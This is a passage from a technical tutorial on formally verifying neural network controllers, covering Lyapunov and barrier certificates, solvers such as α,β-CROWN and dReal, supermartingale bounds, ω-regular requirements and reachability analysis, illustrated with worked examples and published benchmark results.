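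Other operations have their own linear bounds. Where a sine curve bends in only one direction, a chord bounds it on one side and a tangent on the other. Products are harder to bound tightly. If p and q both lie between −r and r, the two standard lower bounds on pq are −rp − rq − r² and rp + rq − r². At p = q = 0 both equal −r², although the product is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, but an expression with many products needs a lot of halving. The continuous-time decrease condition is a sum of products, one for each state variable, and the gradient ∇V introduces more.

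### Splitting the region

The decrease condition shows what happens when the bounds are too loose. For the running example, we can use V(x) = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and require V to fall by at least a quarter at each step. The program then has to show that V(g(x)) − 0.75V(x) is never positive.

The next state lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and on that range the upper lines of the two ReLUs in V add up to 0.3. The lower lines for V(x) all equal zero at x = 0, so they subtract nothing from the 0.3 there. The best upper bound on the whole expression is therefore 0.3, and the condition remains undecided.

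If we split the region at x = 0, every ReLU is linear on each half. For x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, ReLU(−x) is 0 and the next state is exactly 0.5x. The expression becomes 0.5x − 0.75x = −0.25x, which is never positive. The case x ≤ 0 is symmetric, so these two cases complete the proof.

This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The program keeps a list of unproved pieces, computes bounds on each and splits those for which the bounds are inconclusive. When the list is empty, the condition holds everywhere. The simplest rule is to halve a piece along its longest side. It usually works better to split along the coordinate where the slope of the linear bound, multiplied by the width of the piece, is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Instead of dividing the state region, the program can also split a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case. It enforces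 each case with extra multipliers, which are the β in its name.

The bounds have gradients with respect to the networks' weights, so they can also be used in training. *Certified training* penalizes the worst value that the bounds allow on each piece and splits the pieces on which it makes no progress. The tutorial reports that a controller and V trained this way for the planar quadrotor took a fifth as long to verify as a pair trained only on counterexamples.

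### The condition checked over a box

α,β-CROWN works on boxes, but the region to certify is a sublevel set of V, which usually has a curved boundary. Li and colleagues get around this in the tutorial with an either-or condition. For every state x in a box B, at least one of the following must hold:

V(x) ≥ ρ

g(x) is in B and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

For states in B where V is below ρ, the first line is false, so the second must be true. The second line contains the two checks from the previous section, which ensure that a trajectory starting at any of these states stays among them while V shrinks towards zero. All these states therefore belong to the region of attraction. For every other state in B, the first line is true, so the second does not have to be.

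Requiring V to decrease on the whole box and looking for a sublevel set afterwards usually fails, even when a valid V exists. In the version of the running example where the action cannot exceed 0.2, the state x = 1 maps to itself. No function can decrease there, so the requirement fails on any box that contains 1. The either-or condition still holds on the box from −1.2 to 1.2 with V = |x|, ρ = 0.9 and κ = 0.02. The worst case is close to x = 0.9, where the next state is 0.88 and the condition allows 0.882. Requiring a decrease on the whole box is even harder with more state variables, because the box then has many corners outside a rounded sublevel set.

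Ledesma Martin and Pauli nevertheless require the Lyapunov function to decrease throughout a box, except in a small area around the target, and their proofs succeed. But their test systems are easy to control. Their pendulum's motor, for example, can deliver about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum.

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the box only by crossing a face, so the verifier needs to check only the faces. The two-stage method checks that the motion points inwards wherever a face meets the sublevel set.

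### The gap around the target

V doesn't fall at the target and falls very little near it, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof there. Suppose a solver bounds V(g(x)) and V(x) = |x| separately for x between a and b, with a at least zero. In the running example, V(g(x)) is at most 0.5b and V(x) is at least a, so the solver can prove a decrease only if b is less than 2a. A piece that touches zero never meets this condition, however small it is, so the solver keeps splitting forever.

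Most methods therefore leave out a small set around the target, but this can miss a real fault. Suppose the controller in the running example outputs −0.7x + 0.001. Outside |x| < 0.01, V = |x| still falls by at least 40 percent per step, so the proof succeeds. But the system settles at 0.002, so the target is not an equilibrium. According to the two-stage paper by Li and colleagues, *Neural Lyapunov Control* has this kind of fault because it does not ensure that the controller outputs the right action at the target, which makes its convergence guarantee unsound.

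Leaving out a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁, is safer than leaving out an arbitrary box. If V decreases everywhere between c₁ and a larger level c₂, and no trajectory can escape through the faces of the box being verified, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches the small set in finite time and never leaves it. That is enough for most safety requirements, although it doesn't prove convergence to the target.

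A separate argument can close the gap. Hu and colleagues approximate the system near the target by a linear one and compute a quadratic Lyapunov function for it. The linear part makes this function fall at a rate proportional to the squared distance from the target, while the approximation error grows with the cube of the distance. Close enough to the target, the error is therefore too small to stop the function from falling. For the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, they left out a ball of radius 0.1, and by their estimate the argument holds up to a radius of 0.83. The margin was smaller for an iron ball held up by a magnet, where they left out a radius of 0.04 and the estimated limit was 0.062. However, they estimated the size of the error term from its largest value over many sampled states, so this part of the argument is not a proof.

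In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) derive the error term without sampling the network, using the sizes of its weights and bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics. They design the quadratic part of V so that it decreases in a small ball around the target. They demonstrate the method on two systems with two state variables each.

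Numerical tolerances cause similar difficulties. In the tutorial's code example, the condition passes even if V(g(x)) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), provided the excess is less than one millionth. With κ = 0.1, this guarantees only that V falls to about 0.00001, because below that level the tolerance is larger than the required decrease. The engineer should check that the set of states with V below this level is small enough to be harmless.

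### What other solvers accept

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers take a logical formula about numbers and either find values that satisfy it or prove that there are none. To prove a Lyapunov condition, one uses the solver to search for a state that violates it. dReal, which accepts sines, exponentials and tanh, has been the most common choice for neural Lyapunov functions. Much like branch and bound, it bounds the formula and splits the region, but it uses interval bounds, which lose the cancellations that linear bounds keep.

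dReal stops splitting when a piece becomes narrower than a tolerance δ, and then reports a violation. The violation may not be real, so Hu and colleagues sample states in and around the reported piece and add only those that actually violate the conditions to the training data. If dReal reports that no violation exists, its answer is a proof.

*Mixed-integer programming* represents a ReLU exactly with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. Its input is written as z − s, where z is the output, with the constraints

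0 ≤ z ≤ h·a

0 ≤ s ≤ −l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, s is zero and the output equals the input. If a = 0, the output is zero. The solver then finds the largest value of V(g(x)) − V(x) in each cell of the region, and a negative maximum proves the decrease there. The method suits small ReLU networks, but k undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Dynamics that contain a sine must first be replaced by linear bounds, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli obtain from α,β-CROWN.

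| Solver | What it accepts | How it scales |
|---|---|---|
| dReal | Most smooth functions, on a bounded region | Minutes to hours with two state variables |
| Z3, another SMT solver | Polynomials, also on unbounded regions | Poorly for networks |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU networks, with linear bounds for other dynamics | Well for small networks; the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron |
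| Sum of squares | Polynomial dynamics, controller and V | Poorly as the dimension or degree rises |
| α,β-CROWN | Any combination of its supported operations, on a box | Best of the five, but slow from four state variables in continuous time |

### Results from two to twelve state variables

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested six forms of V on an inverted pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. The neural versions of V had 321 to 342 weights, and the controllers had 177. They trained each combination of form and system five times and gave each run 15 minutes. All but one of the 60 runs ended in a proof.

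On the pendulum, the PLNet's certified region had an average area of 132, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic function and 25 to 50 for the other networks. The researchers then enlarged the box ring by ring without retraining, and checked the decrease condition on each new ring. This raised the average to 821 for the PLNet and 324 for the quadratic function. A full run took about four minutes with the PLNet and under three with the quadratic function.

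On the path-tracking task, the PLNet scored slightly higher than the quadratic function before the enlargement (13.6 against 12.1), but afterwards the quadratic function scored more than twice as high as the PLNet (55.8 against 24.2). Additional runs with the PLNet may explain why a simple shape can do so well. The smallest ratio of ν to μ, which forces the sublevel sets to be nearly round, gave the largest certified region on both systems. On the pendulum, the area was 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32. These are single runs, but they are a good reason to try a quadratic function first.

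The two-stage method covers larger systems. The table gives some of its results, with sizes averaged over five runs. Each system has its own units, so sizes are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Size of region | Best earlier method | Evidence for the region | Proof time, α,β-CROWN | Proof time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | 20.2 | Proof | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
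| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 488 | Proof | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 122 | 24.1 | Proof | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 306 | 0.93 | Proof | 76,443 s | No answer |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | 44.5 | Gradient attack found no violation | 209,504 s, for a weaker claim | Not reported |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | None | Sampled trajectories converged | None | None |

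Going from two state variables to four raised the proof time from four seconds to 21 hours. Part of the reason is that halving a box along every side produces four pieces in two dimensions, 16 in four and 64 in six. The products in the continuous-time condition also make the bounds looser. Whenever the verifier finds a violation, it moves one of the two levels, c₁ or c₂, to exclude that state. This only shrinks the region, so the proofs for pieces already checked remain valid. Earlier methods repeated the proof for many values of c₁ and c₂, which would have taken even longer.

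The row for the cart and pole also shows that a successful proof can be of very little use. The best earlier method certified a region of size 0.93, in only one run out of five. Another earlier method succeeded in every run, but its region averaged 0.021 in size, less than a ten-thousandth of the new method's region. A certified region is useful only if it contains the states from which the machine will start.

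Li and colleagues report regions up to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods, but that figure comes from the planar quadrotor, where the evidence for the large region is that an attack found no counterexample. The largest proven improvement is a factor of 330, for the cart and pole. For the quadrotor they proved a weaker claim, in a proof that took 58 hours. They showed that V falls throughout the thin band from 0.2 to 0.20001, so any trajectory that starts in the set where V is at most 0.2 stays there, but they did not prove that it converges.

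For the full quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories converged, but longer attacks often still found states where V did not decrease. In those cases V is not a Lyapunov function on the whole region, although the controller may well be good.

Discrete-time systems with simpler dynamics are easier to verify. The yearly competition for neural network verifiers includes a benchmark of this kind, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark again uses a planar quadrotor with six state variables, but a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines or other smooth curves. Each of the 80 problems covers a randomly chosen ring between two levels of V, and the time limits average only 27 seconds. A proof for one ring doesn't certify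 a whole region of attraction, and it applies only to the network that imitates the quadrotor.

α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed this benchmark, came first of 13 tools in the competition as a whole. The runner-up, vibecheck, came from a team that wrote it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. A verifier is itself a program that may contain errors, and the scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer and a deduction of 150 for a wrong one.

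The organisers also changed how they treat borderline counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted states slightly outside the permitted region, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie within the region, with no tolerance. If the network's output there fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not count the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

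## Certificates for requirements beyond stability

The proofs in the last section had to show that V falls throughout a region, and this was hardest near the target, where V hardly falls. A system that only has to avoid unsafe states needs no target. Proving it safe only requires a boundary that no trajectory crosses. The certificates for random disturbances and for requirements about order and repetition use the same idea.

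### Sets that no trajectory leaves

An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. From every state in the set, the next state is also in the set.
3. It contains no unsafe state.

The first condition puts the trajectory in the set at time 0, and the second keeps it there at every later step.

In the running example, the interval |x| ≤ 0.6 is an inductive invariant because it is exactly the set of starting states, the next state 0.5x lies within 0.3 of zero, and the unsafe states begin at 1.2. The same interval is an inductive invariant for a controller with weight w = 2.2. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = −x(t), so a trajectory from 0.6 alternates between 0.6 and −0.6 forever. Like the frictionless spring, this system is safe but never settles.

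The set of all safe states is often not an invariant. Take the earlier system with a fading push, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d(t) and d(t+1) = 0.5d(t), with pushes of up to 0.8. From x = 1.1 and d = 0.8, which is still a safe state, the next deviation is 1.35. No trajectory from the starting range ever reaches that state, and the invariant has to exclude it. Three inequalities do this together:

|x| ≤ 1.1

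|d| ≤ 0.8

|0.5x + d| ≤ 1.1

All starting states satisfy the inequalities, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.1. The next deviation is 0.5x + d, so the third inequality ensures that the first still holds after one step. The second still holds because the push halves. The expression in the third becomes 0.25x + d, which is at most 0.275 + 0.8 = 1.075, so the third still holds too. The system is therefore safe, which the Lyapunov function x² + 2d² could not prove.

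### Barrier functions in discrete and continuous time

A barrier function B describes an invariant as the set of states where B(x) ≥ 0. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026), in *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications*, give the discrete-time conditions, which with the signs reversed to match this convention are

B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state

B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state

B(g(x)) ≥ λB(x) for every state, with a fixed λ > 0

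If B is at least zero now, the third condition keeps it at least zero at the next step. For the running example, B(x) = 0.6 − |x| works with λ = 0.5, because B(g(x)) = 0.6 − 0.5|x| always exceeds 0.5B(x) = 0.3 − 0.5|x| by 0.3. Using λ makes the third condition stricter than necessary, but once an engineer has fixed λ, the condition is linear in the unknown coefficients of B, so standard optimisation software can search for them.

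The invariant for the fading push needs three functions: B₁ = 1.1 − |x|, B₂ = 0.8 − |d| and B₃ = 1.1 − |0.5x + d|. After one step, B₁ equals the old B₃, B₂ is at least half its old value, and B₃ is at least 0.25B₁ + B₂, so if all three start at zero or above, they stay there. Oumer and colleagues call such a group a vector barrier certificate. B₁ alone would fail because |x| ≤ 1.1 is not an invariant by itself. In general, several simple functions can succeed where no single function of the same form does, but the engineer has to choose a table of multipliers in advance instead of the single number λ.

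In continuous time a trajectory cannot jump over the boundary of the set, so only the boundary matters. If ẋ = g(x), the third condition becomes

∇B(x)·g(x) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) = 0

provided that the gradient is not zero there. For ẋ = −0.5x and B(x) = 0.36 − x², the left side is x², which is 0.36 at the boundary. The troublesome region around the target plays no part in this proof.

### Control barrier functions and the limits of the actuators

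A barrier function concerns one particular controller. A *control barrier function* shows instead that at every state in the set, some available action keeps the system inside. If the dynamics are ẋ = a(x) + b(x)u, with u limited to a range U, the condition for every x with B(x) ≥ 0 is

max over u in U of ∇B(x)·(a(x) + b(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0

for some constant α > 0. The term αB(x) lets B fall while the state is well inside the set, but less and less as the state approaches the boundary.

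Whether such a function exists can depend on the range U. A continuous-time version of the running example is ẋ = 0.2x + u, with u between −0.2 and 0.2. For B(x) = c² − x², under the best action, B changes at the rate 0.4|x| − 0.4x². At the boundary |x| = c, this rate is nonnegative only if c is at most 1. With an unlimited actuator, any c below 1.2 would work. The bound of 1 matches the region of attraction found for one controller in the discrete-time version, but here it applies to every controller. At x = 1.1, for example, the deviation grows at a rate of 0.02 even under the strongest possible correction. If the actuator could deliver only 0.1, the largest c would be 0.5, and the machine would be unsafe from some of its starting states under any controller.

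A control barrier function proves that a safe action exists, but not that the neural network outputs one. To check this, the verifier can replace the maximum in the condition with the network's own action π(x), which gives the condition for an ordinary barrier function. Alternatively, the machine can run a *safety filter*, a small program that checks each action against the inequality and replaces any that fails with the nearest permitted action. The filter keeps the system safe whatever the network outputs, as long as the model of the system is right and the filter runs fast enough. A filter that updates the action every twentieth of a second also needs a safety margin to account for how the system changes between updates.

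### Checking a neural barrier function

When B is a ReLU network, its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where B has no gradient. Some earlier methods assigned the ReLU a slope at its kink. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, argue that this is not rigorous and replace it with an exact condition. On each flat piece that the boundary B = 0 runs through, the gradient is a constant vector w. The set is invariant if and only if, for every such piece, w·g(x) ≥ 0 at every point x of the boundary that lies on it, including points shared with other pieces.

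The function B = 1 − |p| − |v| illustrates this. Its invariant candidate is a diamond with a corner at p = 1, v = 0, where pieces with gradients (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) meet. If the system moves with velocity (−0.1, −0.5) at the corner, the dot products with these gradients are 0.6 and −0.4. The negative product means that the trajectory leaves the diamond through its lower edge. If |v| were assigned a slope of 0 at its kink, the only product would be 0.1, and the violation at that point would go undetected.

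To find the relevant pieces, the program starts with one point where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it locates the boundary. From the piece there, it moves to neighbouring pieces along the boundary until there are no new ones. This covers the entire boundary if it is connected. On each piece, the program minimises w·g(x). A negative value refutes the candidate, even if the minimisation is imperfect. If the program finds no negative value and the dynamics are nonlinear, the solver dReal has to confirm that none exists.

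Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidates and reached a verdict on all of them.

| System | State variables | Proved | Refuted | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.9 s | 774 s |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 s | 19,686 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7.8 s | 22,571 s |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 348 s | 31,113 s |

An exact method that Hongchao Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 settled only five of the 24, all with two state variables. It cannot refute candidates, and it examines every combination of pieces that meet at a point, of which there can be 2ⁿ − 1 for n pieces. The new method still slows down quickly as the network grows. On the system with six state variables, a network with two layers of eight neurons took six minutes, and one with two layers of twelve took almost nine hours.

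Bound propagation, from the last section, gives up exactness for speed. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend it to the gradient of B, which is a product of one matrix per layer. They bound each product with linear functions, approximate the dynamics by linear functions with a guaranteed error bound, and combine the results into one linear inequality per region. The regions are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. If the check yields neither a proof nor a counterexample for a region, the program splits that region across its longest edge. The method handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and accounts for the actuator's limits.

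On six test problems with two to four state variables, Vertovec and colleagues proved every candidate valid, using an ordinary graphics card with six gigabytes of memory. Five proofs took between 1.7 seconds and two and a half minutes each, including one for a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The sixth took 36 minutes and required three million regions. dReal took 635 seconds on the candidate they had proved in 1.7 seconds, and half an hour on one they had proved in six seconds. It ran out of time on two others.

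None of the six problems contains a neural network controller, although the method would accept one as part of the dynamics. The method also checks its condition only for states inside a chosen box. In the cart-and-pole problem, for example, the box limits the pole's angle to 30 degrees either way, but the requirement limits only the cart's position. The engineer therefore still has to check the faces of the box, as in the last section.

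### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

A spacecraft that docks must avoid danger and also arrive. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a certificate that covers both, with two levels β < α and a minimum decrease ε > 0:

V(x) ≤ β for every starting state

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state

V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β

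Along any trajectory, V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the trajectory reaches the goal, so the trajectory cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. V has a lower bound, so it can fall by ε only a finite number of times, and the trajectory must eventually reach the goal. The goal doesn't have to be an equilibrium, but the conditions stop applying once the craft reaches it, so the craft could drift away afterwards.

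In their case study, a 12-kilogram spacecraft with thrusters of one newton in each direction moves in two dimensions to dock with another. Its speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between the two craft. Obeying this speed limit was harder to learn than docking. In 4,000 simulated runs, a controller with two layers of 16 neurons docked every time but stayed within the limit in only 30 percent of them.

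For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a network for V with two layers of 30, and trained both against counterexamples. They gave each run twelve hours. With the conditions above, only one run out of 25 succeeded, for the smallest set of starting positions. They then fixed V at −10 on the goal and at 1.2 on the unsafe states, so that the network had to learn V only in between. With this change, all five runs succeeded for starting positions up to two metres from the target in each coordinate, two out of five succeeded for positions up to three metres, and none succeeded beyond that.

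Chaining certificates extended the range to eleven metres. The first controller brings the craft to the dock from nearby. The second starts further out and only has to bring the craft into the region that the first certificate covers, and so on through five stages. A simple program switches from one controller to the next. The whole chain took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage.

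The proof gives only a very loose bound on when the craft arrives. The certified decrease per step, ε, was one ten-millionth, so the proof allows V to take up to ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. In the simulations, most of the controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. A requirement with a deadline would need a much larger ε.

### Random disturbances

If a disturbance has a known limit, an invariant only has to hold under every disturbance within that limit. Some systems have no useful invariant of this kind. Suppose the actuator in the running example has a 10% chance of failing at each step, independently of earlier failures, and that the action is zero when it fails. A deviation x then grows to 1.2x if the actuator fails and shrinks to 0.5x otherwise. Four failures in a row take the deviation from 0.6 to 1.244, so safety is not guaranteed, but one can still bound the probability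 that the system ever becomes unsafe.

The bound uses a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never higher than its present value. The money of a gambler who plays a fair or unfavourable game is the standard example. Suppose that a function V of the state meets three conditions:

V(x) ≥ 0 for every state

V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state

the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x), for every state that is not unsafe

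Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(start). If we freeze each trajectory as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of V over all trajectories at any time T is at most V(start), because V never rises on average. If p is the fraction of trajectories that have become unsafe by time T, this average is also at least p, because V is at least 1 on those trajectories and at least 0 on the rest. So p ≤ V(start) for every T, and therefore over an infinite horizon.

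For the unreliable actuator, V = |x|/1.2 meets the conditions, because its expected next value is 0.1 × 1.2V + 0.9 × 0.5V = 0.57V. V is at most 0.5 at the start, so the system becomes unsafe with a probability of at most 50 percent. This bound is correct but weak. The function V = (|x|/1.2)¹² also meets the conditions, with an expected next value of 0.89V, and gives a bound of 1/4096, or 0.024 percent. The true probability from x = 0.6 is just over 0.01 percent, almost all of it from the actuator failing on each of the first four steps. A high bound may therefore be due to the choice of V rather than to a dangerous system.

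*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) uses the same bound to prove that something happens with at least a given probability. In its example, a number starts at 10, rises by one with probability 0.51 and falls by one otherwise, and stops at 0. One function shows that the number reaches 50 with probability at most 0.38. Another shows that it is certain to reach either 0 or 50. It therefore reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62; the true value is 0.67. Replacing 50 with 100 raises the proved bound to 0.66.

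Noise that never fades rules out a useful infinite-horizon bound. If every step of the running example adds normally distributed noise, the deviation is certain to pass 1.2 eventually, though it may take an enormous time. For a finite horizon, the condition can be relaxed to let V rise on average by a small amount c per step. The same argument then shows that the probability of becoming unsafe within T steps is at most V(start) + cT. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and V = x²/1.44, c is about 0.007. For a system starting from zero, this bounds the probability of becoming unsafe within ten steps at about seven percent, which is again far above the true value.

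The continuous-time bound has the same form. In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) prove that if V does not rise on average where it is below c, a trajectory stays in that region with a probability of at least 1 − V(start)/c. If V starts at a tenth of c, this probability is at least 90 percent. If V also falls on average everywhere in the region except at the target, the trajectory converges to it with at least the same probability. The average rate of change includes a term for the curvature of V, because random movement in any direction from the bottom of a bowl leads upwards. Convergence is possible only because the model assumes that the noise vanishes at the target. Su and colleagues train V as a neural network and check the conditions with dReal.

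### Order and repetition

A robot that has to pick up a part before entering a press needs a variable that records the pick-up. An *automaton* generalises this variable. It has a finite number of modes and a rule that chooses the next mode from the current mode and a few yes-or-no facts about the current state, such as whether the robot is at the press. The verifier joins the automaton to the system, so the state becomes a pair of x and the mode q, and the certificate becomes a function of both. Requirements that a finite automaton can track over an infinite run are called *ω-regular*. They include every requirement expressible in linear temporal logic, a common specification language.

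*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the construction with a number that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random amount between −2 and 1, but if the number passes 100, it stays where it is. The requirement is that the number keep returning to zero or below. An automaton with two modes enters the second mode each time this happens, so the requirement becomes "visit the second mode infinitely often". The number drifts downwards but has a tiny chance of getting stuck above 100, so the requirement holds with a probability slightly below 1. The first certificates for ω-regular requirements that hold only with a stated probability appeared in 2025, in this paper and in work by Abate and colleagues.

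Every ω-regular requirement can be written as one or more statements of the form "A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often", all of which must hold. This form is called *reactivity*.

| Requirement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter an unsafe state | An alarm mode that switches on at the first unsafe state and stays on | Nothing |
| Settle in a target region | Any state outside the region | Nothing |
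| Keep returning to the charger | Any state | A state at the charger |
| If orders keep coming, keep delivering | A new order | A delivery |

For systems without randomness, Oumer and colleagues give two simple rules for proving how often a robot visits a place. Suppose a robot moves around a loop of 20 positions, one per step, with a charger at position 0. The number of steps needed to reach the charger falls by one at every step, except when the robot leaves the charger and the number jumps from 0 to 19. In general, a function proves that the robot always returns to the charger if it is never negative and falls by a fixed amount at every step that starts elsewhere. It may rise by any amount on a step that starts at the charger. To prove that a robot visits a place only finitely often, one needs a nonnegative function that falls by a fixed amount at every visit and never rises.

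The obvious extension to random systems is to require a fixed decrease on average. But this excludes some systems that do meet the requirement.

### A true property that the earlier certificates missed

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) describe a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. A gambler whose balance falls below zero may borrow without limit, but while in debt wins each bet with probability only (1 − ε)/2, for some small ε > 0. The casino wants to know whether every gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there forever. In reactivity form, A is the set of nonnegative balances and B is empty.

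The answer is yes, with probability 1. In a fair game, any balance eventually falls below zero. From there, the gambler returns to zero with probability at most r = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The probability of at least n returns is therefore at most rⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, r is about 0.82 and the probability of at least 50 returns is less than one in 20,000.

A certificate V that falls by a fixed amount η on average at every step cannot prove that a gambler betting on a fair coin will end up in debt with probability 1. If V is never negative and falls by η on average until the gambler is in debt, the expected time until then is at most V(start)/η, which is finite. But for a fair coin the expected time is infinite. Abate and Ichtchenko report that all earlier certificates for ω-regular requirements fail on this example if they assign a single real number to each state. A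 rule whose certificates assign probability distributions to the states was already known to be complete, but such certificates are hard to find automatically.

Their own method splits the proof into two parts. The first shows that debt is hard to escape, using a supermartingale that equals 1 while the gambler is solvent and rᵏ at a debt of k dollars, where r is below 1. This function is at most r in debt, so by the supermartingale bound the probability of becoming solvent again is also at most r. The second part shows that every solvent gambler eventually falls into debt, using a function W that equals the balance plus one for a solvent gambler and zero for one in debt. Because the coin is fair, a solvent gambler's W stays the same on average, but at every step it falls by one with probability 1/2. A known rule for proving that random programs terminate requires only that W never rise on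 average and that it have a fixed chance of falling by a fixed amount.

In general, the method looks for an *absorbing region*, a set of states outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1. From every state, the system must be certain to reach either B or this region. If it visits B infinitely often, it meets the requirement. If it instead keeps visiting the absorbing region, it has at least a fixed chance on each visit of never returning to A, so it returns to A only finitely often. For requirements that hold with a probability below 1, the proof also uses a region that the system may leave and a supermartingale that bounds the probability of leaving it.

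### What completeness guarantees

A proof rule is *complete* if every system that meets the requirement has a certificate that satisfies the rule. Abate and Ichtchenko prove completeness for requirements that hold with probability 1 on countable state spaces, whose states can be numbered, such as the casino's balances in whole dollars. If the requirement holds with a lower probability, there is a certificate that proves a bound as close to that probability as desired.

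Suitable absorbing regions also exist for continuous states, such as a robot's positions and speeds, but the rules that Abate and Ichtchenko use for the second part of the proof are known to be complete only for countable state spaces. Their theorem also assumes a fixed controller, and they leave open whether it extends to searching for one.

Even on a countable state space, the theorem guarantees only that a certificate exists. One of the absorbing regions in the proof consists of the states from which the system returns to A with probability at most one half. Writing down that region requires knowing the probability of return from every state, which is about as hard as the original problem. The converse theorems for Lyapunov functions have the same weakness.

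A neural network may also be unable to represent the certificate. The function rᵏ in the casino meets its condition with equality at every level of debt, so a network that approximates it closely can still violate the condition at some levels. Another certificate may leave more room for error, but the theorem does not establish whether a network of a given size can represent one, or whether a solver could check it in a reasonable time. Abate and Ichtchenko describe automation as an open question. Henzinger and colleagues and Abate and colleagues automated searches in 2025, but only for polynomial certificates of a chosen degree.

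## Computing every state the controller can reach

A completeness theorem guarantees that a certificate exists, but the verifier still has to find it. *Reachability analysis* avoids that search. It starts from the set of initial states and computes the states the closed loop can reach at each step, up to the horizon.

### One enclosure after another

The exact reachable sets usually can't be computed, so the verifier computes an over-approximation for each step t, called an *enclosure* E(t). E(0) contains all the starting states. E(t+1) contains the next state g(x) for every x in E(t), under every permitted disturbance, so the state of every trajectory at step t is in E(t).

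To prove the system avoids danger up to step T, the verifier checks that none of the enclosures from E(0) to E(T) contains an unsafe state. To prove it reaches a goal, the verifier checks that at least one enclosure lies entirely in the goal region. This check is stricter than the requirement, because different trajectories may reach the goal at different steps. For machines that move continuously, most tools also enclose the states between controller updates, because a collision can happen then too.

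A proof over T steps does not cover later steps unless some enclosure E(k) lies inside the set of starting states. In that case, every trajectory is back among states that the proof has already covered, so the proof extends to all later steps. In the running example, this happens after one step. Many systems never return to their starting set, such as a car that drives to a parking space.

### How intervals raise false alarms

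In the first section, the crude interval method gave a false alarm for the running example, with bounds of ±1.14 and then ±2.17. The 1.14 comes from combining x = 0.6 with u = 0.42, an action the controller takes only at x = −0.6. The method therefore includes an impossible trajectory on which the controller pushes the wrong way at full strength.

The error compounds because each step of this method turns an interval with centre c and radius r into one with centre 0.5c and radius 1.9r, although the true radius is 0.5r.

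Dividing the starting range into small pieces helps, because the centres still move correctly, but the number of pieces needed rises quickly with the number of steps. To prove safety over ten steps, the radius of each piece multiplied by 1.9¹⁰ (about 613) must stay below about 1.2, which takes 307 pieces. Twenty steps take about 188,000 pieces. With several state variables, the verifier would have to divide the range of each one.

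Boxes also lose the dependence between one state variable and another. For example, the state (p, v) of a frictionless mass on a spring rotates around the origin. After an eighth of a full swing, a square of starting states has turned by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the verifier draws a new box after every eighth, the box is 16 times its original width after one full swing, although the true set is back where it began. Smaller steps make the box grow faster, and its growth per swing approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink. Researchers call this the *wrapping effect*.

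### Sets that remember where they came from

The linear bounds used to prove Lyapunov conditions preserve the dependence between the state and the action within one step. A verifier can also treat all T steps as one calculation, with T copies of the controller and the dynamics, and bound the final state by linear functions of the starting state. This also preserves the dependence between variables and between steps. But the calculation grows with T, and the approximation errors at each step affect all later steps.

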